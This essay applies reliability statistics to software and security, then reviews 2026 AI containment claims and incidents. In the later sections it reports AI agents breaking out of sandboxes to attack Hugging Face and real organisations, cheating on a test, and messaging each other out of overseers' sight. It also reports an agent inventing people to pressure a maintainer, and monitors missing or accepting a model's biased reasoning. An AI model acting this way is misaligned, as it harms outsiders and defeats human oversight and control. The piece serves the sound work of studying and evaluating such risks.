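For small *p*, the left side is very close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup>. So *pn* must equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, and the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, day and night, those trials would take almost six years, and a single failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million.

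Higher confidence requires more testing. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failing. The tester can be 99% confident that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands, if the tests resemble real use and the tester never mistakes a failure for a success.

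Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, treats every possible failure rate as equally likely before any trials. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance that the next trial fails is then 1/(*n* + 2).

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Laplace's estimate for the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 3 million |

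Laplace's figure is lower because it is an estimate, whereas 3/*n* is a cautious upper limit. For long runs, both fall only in inverse proportion to the number of trials, so supporting a probability ten times lower takes ten times as much testing.

The same arithmetic applies to a track record. If a company's last ten products all succeeded, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next one will not. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider even this kind of estimate optimistic, because a new product is never quite like the old ones. Even if none of the 5,356 certified products in the sec-certs study had ever had a flaw, the bound on the chance of a flaw in the next product would be about one in 1,800, far above one in a million.

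### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil aviation requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

They asked what an engineer who starts with no opinion can conclude from a clean test. If the software has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

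*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without one. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a test lasting a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is more than 1.1 million years with one copy running, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

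Fixing faults during a test helps less and less as the test goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the ones left rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers rarely start with no opinion. They may know that a skilled team built the software by a good method. But short tests add little to such beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. The engineer can conclude this only if they already thought the chance was nearly even before the test.

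Much faster computers have since made far more simulated testing possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their look back at the paper, but say the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment is trustworthy. They also say that, contrary to a common misreading, they never set a fixed limit such as one in 10,000. They think the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

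### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can combine prior beliefs with test results, but it normally requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which few experts can supply. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on critical software get very little of this practice.

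Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs from the expert. It calculates the answer from the least favourable set of probabilities that agrees with those beliefs.

Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. The expert has not described the other 1%, so before any tests the method assumes that the system always fails in that case. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most about 1.05%. But a system that always fails would fail its first test, and after 50 demands without a failure the limit drops to 0.057%. It can never drop below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, because the expert said nothing about lower rates.

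To reach a lower limit, the expert has to accept some chance that the system has no relevant faults at all. If the expert puts that chance at 90%, 1,000 demands without a failure bring the limit down to about one in 31,000. At 10%, the same tests bring it down only to about one in 2,400, so the limit depends largely on the expert's opinion.

Strigini and Povyakalo use the method to predict how long a system will keep working. If a safety system in a fleet of cars has a 50% chance of being free of faults and the fleet runs for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is more than 80% even in the worst case. Over longer future periods, this worst-case chance falls back towards 50%.

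This method is a good reply to the complaint that prior beliefs are arbitrary, because it needs few of them and makes their effect visible. It does not overturn the results of 1993, since a low figure still requires either a great many tests or a strong belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that assumptions that are cautious for one question may be optimistic for another, and that small departures from independent trials can change the answer considerably.

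If trials may depend on each other, more successes can reduce confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how this happens when the other evidence is weak. A very long run without failures could mean that the system is excellent, but a cautious assessor also has to allow for the possibility that it is not quite good enough and its successes come in long streaks.

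Developers can limit the effect of such doubts by starting with a small deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving vehicles that bases each stage of deployment on a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead. The prediction improves as safe operation continues.

### Why an attacker breaks these formulas

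All these methods assume that the tests resemble future use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An attacker changes the environment by deliberately looking for cases that ordinary use almost never produces.

Suppose a program accepts any 64-bit number and fails on only one of them. A random test has about one chance in 18 quintillion of finding that number, but someone who notices the mistake in the code can make the program fail every time. A fault that would appear once in 5,000 years of normal running is no safer than a common one once an attacker knows about it. Similarly, devices exchanged WPA2's messages successfully every day for more than a decade, and this was no evidence against the KRACK attack.

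One could count attackers instead of inputs. If 300 people try to break a system and all fail, the 3/*n* rule suggests that fewer than 1% of such people could succeed. But the rule holds only if the next attacker is drawn at random from the same population and the 300 worked independently. People who test security tend to use the same tools and look for the same kinds of mistake, much like the laboratories that kept passing Infineon's library.

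Skill matters even more, because a team's failure suggests that weaker teams would probably fail too, but not that stronger ones would. The other people who tested Washington's voting website got nowhere, and officials could have learned nothing from those failures about what the Michigan team would do. A few attempts by people at least as capable as the expected attacker, with more time and better information, are better evidence than thousands of casual ones. But counting so few failures cannot establish a low probability of breach. After one failed attack by an excellent team, Laplace's rule gives the next such team a one-in-three chance of success.

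The chance of a breach also depends on how many attackers a system faces. Showing that each attacker has at most a one in 3,000 chance of getting in would take 9,000 independent attempts that all fail. If the chance is one in 3,000, there is a 28% chance that at least one of 1,000 equally capable attackers gets in.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

If testing cannot justify a figure of one in a million, the figure must rest on an argument, such as a mathematical proof or an estimate of the work an attack requires. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculated this way is the probability of disaster assuming the argument is sound. People need a probability that also accounts for the chance that the argument is mistaken.

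If *X* is a breach and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a designer claims a one-in-a-million chance of a breach. The argument is 99% likely to be sound, and if it is not, the chance of a breach is 10%. The formula gives

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The total is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the designer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the designer lowered their figure to one in a billion.

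Ord and colleagues had good reason to worry about mistakes. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They also examine the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven. To address the fear that collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, the report relied on an analysis that used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

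The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but people could not have observed anything else, since nobody would be alive on a destroyed planet. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had already been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate figure for the chance of disaster if the argument fails.

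Having 99% confidence in the argument for a security claim is often too high. An error in the published security proof for OCB2 went unnoticed for 14 years, and SIKE rested on a problem that turned out to be easy to solve. A computer-checked proof about a small program deserves more confidence, but someone still has to judge whether the proof covers what an attacker can do.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar but stricter practice that engineers used earlier. Engineers estimated how likely a design's assumptions were to hold and, to be safe, assumed that the system would fail whenever those assumptions were false. Under this rule, a 1% chance that the assumptions are false means a total risk of at least 1%.

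### Are the added numbers only guesses?

Nobody measured the 1% or the 10%, and other guesses give very different totals for the same claim of one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Chance of a breach if it is | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1 in 20 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |

But leaving out the second term is also a guess, because it assumes the term is zero, which is the least plausible value. For the total to stay near one in a million, the probability that the argument fails times the probability of a breach if it fails must be about one in a million or less. If the probability of a breach after such a failure is 10%, the argument must be at least 99.999% likely to be sound. Nobody has a record of 100,000 comparable security arguments to support that figure.

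Bishop and colleagues avoid guessing what happens when the stronger claim is wrong by assuming the worst. If an expert has doubt *x* about a claimed failure rate *y*, the chance of failure is at most

*x* + *y* − *xy*

The expert's doubt matters as much as the claimed rate. To be sure that the probability of breach is under one in a thousand, an expert needs 99.91% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

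Decision-makers also cannot wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers commonly work with imprecise and contested expert estimates, and have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a risk estimate of one in a million tends to raise it, because nearly any other value is higher. Uncertainty about a moderate estimate, such as 40%, could lower it as easily as raise it. They apply the same reasoning to their own paper. In their example, a report claims a risk of one in a billion, and their method raises it to one in a million. Even a reader who gives the method only a 10% chance of being right should raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

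The objection is valid against treating the corrected total as a measurement, because "one in a thousand" is no more exact than the guesses behind it. An honest assessor would give a range. But weak evidence for the correction cannot make the original figure credible, so a claim far below one in a thousand needs its own evidence that the argument behind it is unusually reliable.

The best evidence of that kind is a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions. A safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN combined three arguments about black holes the collider might produce. The first was that they would decay at once. The second was that if they did not decay, they would keep their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown whether such black holes were dangerous. The third relied on the survival of dense stars. The analysis would fail only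 if all three arguments failed.

### Layers of protection

Designers use the same reasoning when they put several protections around a system. If five layers each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is

0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a common cause failure, one fault that defeats every layer at once. It could be a stolen administrator's password or a flaw in the kernel that all the layers run on. The total becomes

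0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.02

The risk is now about 2%, which is 2,000 times the first answer. Halving the probability of the common cause would reduce the risk far more than adding a sixth layer of the same kind, which would make almost no difference.

Layers can fail together even without a shared fault, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose a system has five layers, which fail independently for any one attacker. Nine attackers in ten are amateurs, who get through each layer 1% of the time, and the tenth is an expert, who gets through each layer 91% of the time. The expert gets through all five layers 62% of the time, so the overall chance of a breach is about 6%. Each layer fails 10% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives 0.001%, which is too low by a factor of more than 6,000.

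Software has a similar problem, because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli also show how much a calculation can depend on assuming independence. They take three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on the result, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1%. At such low rates, testing cannot establish whether the versions fail independently. In another of their examples, testers could run the system for 100 years and most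 likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Layers are still worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different versions of a program is more reliable than using a single version. But the gain is smaller than multiplying the layers' failure probabilities would suggest, and a designer who claims it should explain why the layers would not fail together.

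Britain's nuclear industry faced this question in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B reactor. The reactor's shutdown software was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The reactor also had a second, simpler shutdown system built in hardware, and a review found that the plant would be safe enough if the software failed no more than once in 1,000 demands. Regulators accepted this weaker claim, and later tests that imitated real demands supported it with high confidence. Industry guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

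## What have AI developers and evaluators said about containment, and what happened next?

The regulators of Sizewell B had a number to argue about, but public assurances about AI systems have mostly been phrases such as "very low" or "highly isolated". Some describe how likely a model's own actions are to contribute to a catastrophe. Others are about containment, which means keeping an AI system from reaching networks, machines or data outside its permitted environment.

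Either kind of assurance can fail without the other. A model could break out of a test and do only minor damage. It could also help cause a catastrophe without leaving its developer's network, for instance by quietly doing bad work on safety research. An escape therefore refutes a claim that the model was isolated, but does not by itself refute a low rating for catastrophic risk.

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed within about two weeks that AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) had attacked outsiders during security tests. By then, Anthropic had been publishing catastrophe ratings for nine months.

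### The early ratings

The first was a pilot covering the Claude models in use in the summer of 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An action is misaligned if it serves an end the developer did not intend. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) used August 20 as the cutoff for evidence, so the evidence was already more than two months old when the rating was published on October 28.

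Anthropic gave three main reasons. Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of unassisted work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Two of the nine dangers Anthropic considered were containment failures, in which a model copies itself out of the company or keeps running inside it without permission.

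METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined drafts of the report before publication. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably monitoring would work. An earlier version of the review listed 23 problems and the published version listed 12, partly because Anthropic revised its report in the meantime, much as vendors fix their products during a Common Criteria evaluation.

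In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible". On March 12 METR (2026) agreed again, with stronger reservations. Anthropic's main evidence about what the model could not do alone was a small survey of its own employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* also notes that Anthropic made relatively few predictions that could turn out false, and did not say how much misbehaviour would count against the claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, outsiders can hardly tell whether later misbehaviour refutes the claim.

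METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A few weeks without major incidents is weak evidence about rare failures. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems during a test in January. METR's remark was still correct, because it covered only public use. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the January break-in at the time, and METR could count only the incidents that somebody had noticed.

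METR then examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concludes that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

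The companies could not veto that report, but they could have withdrawn silently partway through. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Any resulting bias would probably make the companies look safer than they were.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

A week after METR published, agents in training at OpenAI reached the internet without permission. Other agents later escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

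When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, it described the test setting as "a highly isolated environment". Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which a model works. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to see what the models could do at full strength. Two models took part in the intrusion. The main one was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol.

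OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training got onto the internet | An internal team saw some of this at around the time |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | A second alert followed an outage, and responders found that someone had taken over a shared internal service | Took the service offline, then blocked the known weaknesses |
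| July 7 | | Resumed the security tests |
| July 8 | Agents got onto the internet again | |
| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A third alert, about activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began an investigation and started stopping the tests |
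| July 20 | | Connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in, and told the public about it, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, which came 11 days after the agents had reached the internet for the second time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings of May, June and early July in the announcement, and made them public five weeks later.

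According to OpenAI, one team saw in May that agents were leaving each other messages, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know this had been happening or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a set of flaws, fixed the ones they knew about, and restarted the tests within two days, after which the agents found more flaws.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, looking for answers to their test. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. In many cases the agents had already found the answer days earlier by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read about a second check on their answers, though OpenAI's version of the test did not use that check.

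OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company's offices. It reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved and that OpenAI had defined the relevant period as July 7 to 13. That period excluded all three earlier warnings and the final alert, so what the public knows about OpenAI's response comes mainly from OpenAI.

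The test environment counts as "broken within its claim" because it was meant to keep the models off the internet, and they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. However, both descriptions of the environment date from after the breach, so they are evidence of what OpenAI believed about its sandbox, not of a promise to anybody. The incident was also a common cause failure, because the separate sandboxes all relied on the same internal service.

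OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be so, but staff let the run continue after the alert of June 27. A more relevant change is the new rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

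METR's forecast from May stands up fairly well, so the verdict is "held so far". OpenAI's agents had permission to run, but not to work together, go online or attack anyone. They did so anyway, and for days nobody at the company realised. That comes close to a rogue deployment. It was robust enough to resume after the clean-up of July 5 erased the agents' messages, but OpenAI could shut it down once it understood what was happening. However, METR was judging the agents of February and March, and OpenAI trained the main model in this incident later.

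### Anthropic's tests were online

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by July 24. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

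Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of its test environments. The outside firm Irregular had built them, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left them connected. Both companies believed the environments were offline, and Claude's instructions said they were. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

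Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published. Neither had noticed the intrusion, which might never have been discovered without the search. Irregular's work for OpenAI had a similar fault. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models, mistakenly given internet access, had also attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional company. The two competing developers had both relied on Irregular to isolate their models, and the isolation failed in both cases.

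The verdict here is "not deployed as assured". The connection was open, so even a flawless hypervisor would have made no difference.

Anthropic argued in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. The company withdrew that interpretation on September 9. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company had been too confident about Claude's beliefs, since its only evidence was Claude's own account of them.

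Anthropic's researchers tested this by restarting one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its run and editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

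The September update also corrected the total to four incidents in seven runs. The July search had missed a group of records that turned out to involve internet access, including those of the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. This search supports claims about past incidents much better than the first one did, but Anthropic used Claude to review the records flagged by the search's first stage, so the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises misbehaviour by Claude.

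Anthropic found that in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The later models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another new kind, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about being in a simulation, the same biased reasoning that kept the attack going. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with wide access to records and staff.

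### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made its own disclosure in early August. It had deliberately left internet access on to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it.

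On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. At OpenAI, by contrast, on-call staff linked an alert to a specific test on June 27 and let the test continue.

AISI deserves credit for responding within an hour of the alert, but the agents' behaviour had begun on July 25, up to three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and the agents had approached real people before the alert. The malicious code did no known damage because a human maintainer refused to accept it. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. It also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough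 as models improved.

AISI had not claimed that the agents were offline, so no such claim was broken. It isolated them from its own internal systems, and that barrier was intact at the end, but AISI also reports that no agent tried to get through it. A barrier counts as "held so far" only if there have been serious attempts to get through it, so this one gets no verdict.

### From "very low" to "low"

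Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a new rating on August 14, raising its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which the company does not plan to release.

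The rating depends on eight claims. The third, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a study of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but Anthropic produced all four, and a blind spot in how it looks for misalignment could weaken several at once. In September Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that in the summer's incidents.

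The August report also revealed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. These filters are meant to stop people from misusing a model, not to keep the model inside a network, but the verdict is the same as for the open internet connections, "not deployed as assured". In both cases, Anthropic believed for months that a protection was in place and learned otherwise only when it reviewed its own records.

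METR reviewed Anthropic's misalignment rating on October 20. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

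This review was less thorough than the earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it or redact anything, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Anthropic would probably have vetoed the review if it had wanted only praise.

| Statement | What it is about | What happened next | Verdict |
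|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025: "very low, but not fully negligible" | Catastrophe | None reported | Held so far |
| Anthropic and METR, February and March 2026: "very low but not negligible" | Catastrophe | None reported, but an earlier break-in came to light in August | Held so far, on weaker grounds than METR knew |
| METR, May 2026: small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | What agents could do | OpenAI's agents acted without permission until OpenAI shut them down | Held so far |
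| OpenAI, July 2026: "a highly isolated environment" | Isolation | Agents had already got out | Broken within its claim |
| Anthropic, in its instructions to Claude: no internet access | Isolation | The connection was open | Not deployed as assured |
| AISI: agents kept apart from its other systems | Isolation | No agent tried to get through | None, because nothing tested it |
| Anthropic, July 2026: closer to an operational failure | Cause of the incidents | Further experiments pointed to the models as well | Withdrawn by Anthropic in September |
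| Anthropic's bioweapon filters | Misuse by people | Off for eleven months in contractors' exchanges | Not deployed as assured |
| Anthropic, August 2026: "low" | Catastrophe | None reported | Held so far |

The verdict "held so far" is only weak evidence that the catastrophe ratings were right. One catastrophe would be strong evidence against "very low", but almost anyone would have predicted a year without one, including people who thought the risk was several times higher. The ratings also cover actions that contribute to later catastrophes, so a failure might not be visible yet.

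The isolation failures still matter for the ratings, because the ratings rely partly on isolation. One of Anthropic's four arguments about Opus 4.6 in February was that the model would find it very difficult to do ambitious harm while security and monitoring safeguards were in place. The August report also lists sandboxing during training and tests among the measures that block harmful actions. When a sandbox turns out to be open, the rest of the argument has to support the rating without it. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" after the incidents was a reasonable response.

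METR agreed with the new rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and progress in AI will weaken that reason more directly than its other reasons. In October 2025, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 became unreliable after tens of minutes of independent work. In the four incidents disclosed by September 2026, each of Claude's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

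## What probability can be put on containing a capable AI?

Readers have to guess what probability a rating of "low" means. In the older record, about 7% of certified products had a publicly known flaw, and the true share is probably higher. That figure is a starting point for an estimate, but those products mostly faced human attackers working from outside. A capable AI in a sandbox is in a different position, and some of the differences favour the developer.

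### Does the older record carry over?

An AI agent starts inside the barrier, with a working computer and hours to study it. The closest match in the older record is a hypervisor under attack from a rented virtual machine. Hypervisors have repeatedly failed to stop such attacks, including attacks by AI models in 2026.

AIs also make far more attempts than human hackers, because skilled hackers are scarce and a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that security tests push models to get around obstacles persistently and creatively, and that evaluators run these tests many thousands of times. Copies can share discoveries too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during the Hugging Face incident.

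A record without breaches also goes out of date quickly. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. Better models also help defenders. Anthropic now has unreleased models try to escape from its sandboxes so that staff can fix the holes the models find.

However, a developer has powers over its AI agent that chip makers never had over their attackers. Staff can record every command the agent gives, cut its network connection and switch it off. They can also run it in an environment with few tools and nothing valuable within reach.

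Many of the older breaches required someone to physically handle the hardware. Roche had to open the YubiKey's case, and the 2025 enclave attacks involved fitting a circuit board to a server. An AI system can do neither without a person's help.

A model may also never try to escape. The people in the older record set out to break something, whereas most AI agents have tasks they can finish without leaving the sandbox. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Anthropic's far larger search of its own records found only four serious incidents.

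These advantages help only if developers use them, and in 2026 they often did not. OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off during the tests. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. The older record is a fair guide to how often skilled attackers find holes in a barrier, but not to how often a model will look for one or how fast staff will react.

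### Three factors

For a serious breach, the model has to attempt it, the attempt has to succeed, and nobody must stop it in time. The probability is therefore

P(breach) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(not stopped in time, given success)

Risk analysts already use similar formulas. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites one that multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that harm follows.

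A test often provides evidence about only one of these factors. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, notes that Claude Mythos Preview once broke out of a sandbox because a simulated user had told it to, and then attacked nobody. That is good evidence that an attempt can succeed, but not that the model would make one unprompted.

A single run is weak evidence of what a model will attempt. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model stopped attacking once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic reports that when it restarted the model from various points in the run, the model carried on attacking in most of the repeats, so its restraint may have been luck rather than good judgement.

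Suppose a company plans to use a new model for a year of ordinary programming work inside a sandbox. A breach means an agent gets into an outside system without permission before anyone stops it. The figures below are illustrative guesses. The last column shows how the result changes if one factor moves from low to high while the other two stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Chance of a breach if only this factor changes |
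|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some agent attempts a breach | 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.08% to 7.2% |
| At least one attempt succeeds | 10% | 40% | 80% | 0.2% to 1.6% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 5% | 20% | 60% | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| All three multiplied | 0.005% | 0.8% | 43% | |

Most of the uncertainty in this probability comes from the chance that a model tries to break out, because so little is known about how often models do so during ordinary work. Studying that would narrow the estimate much more than further research on the sandbox itself.

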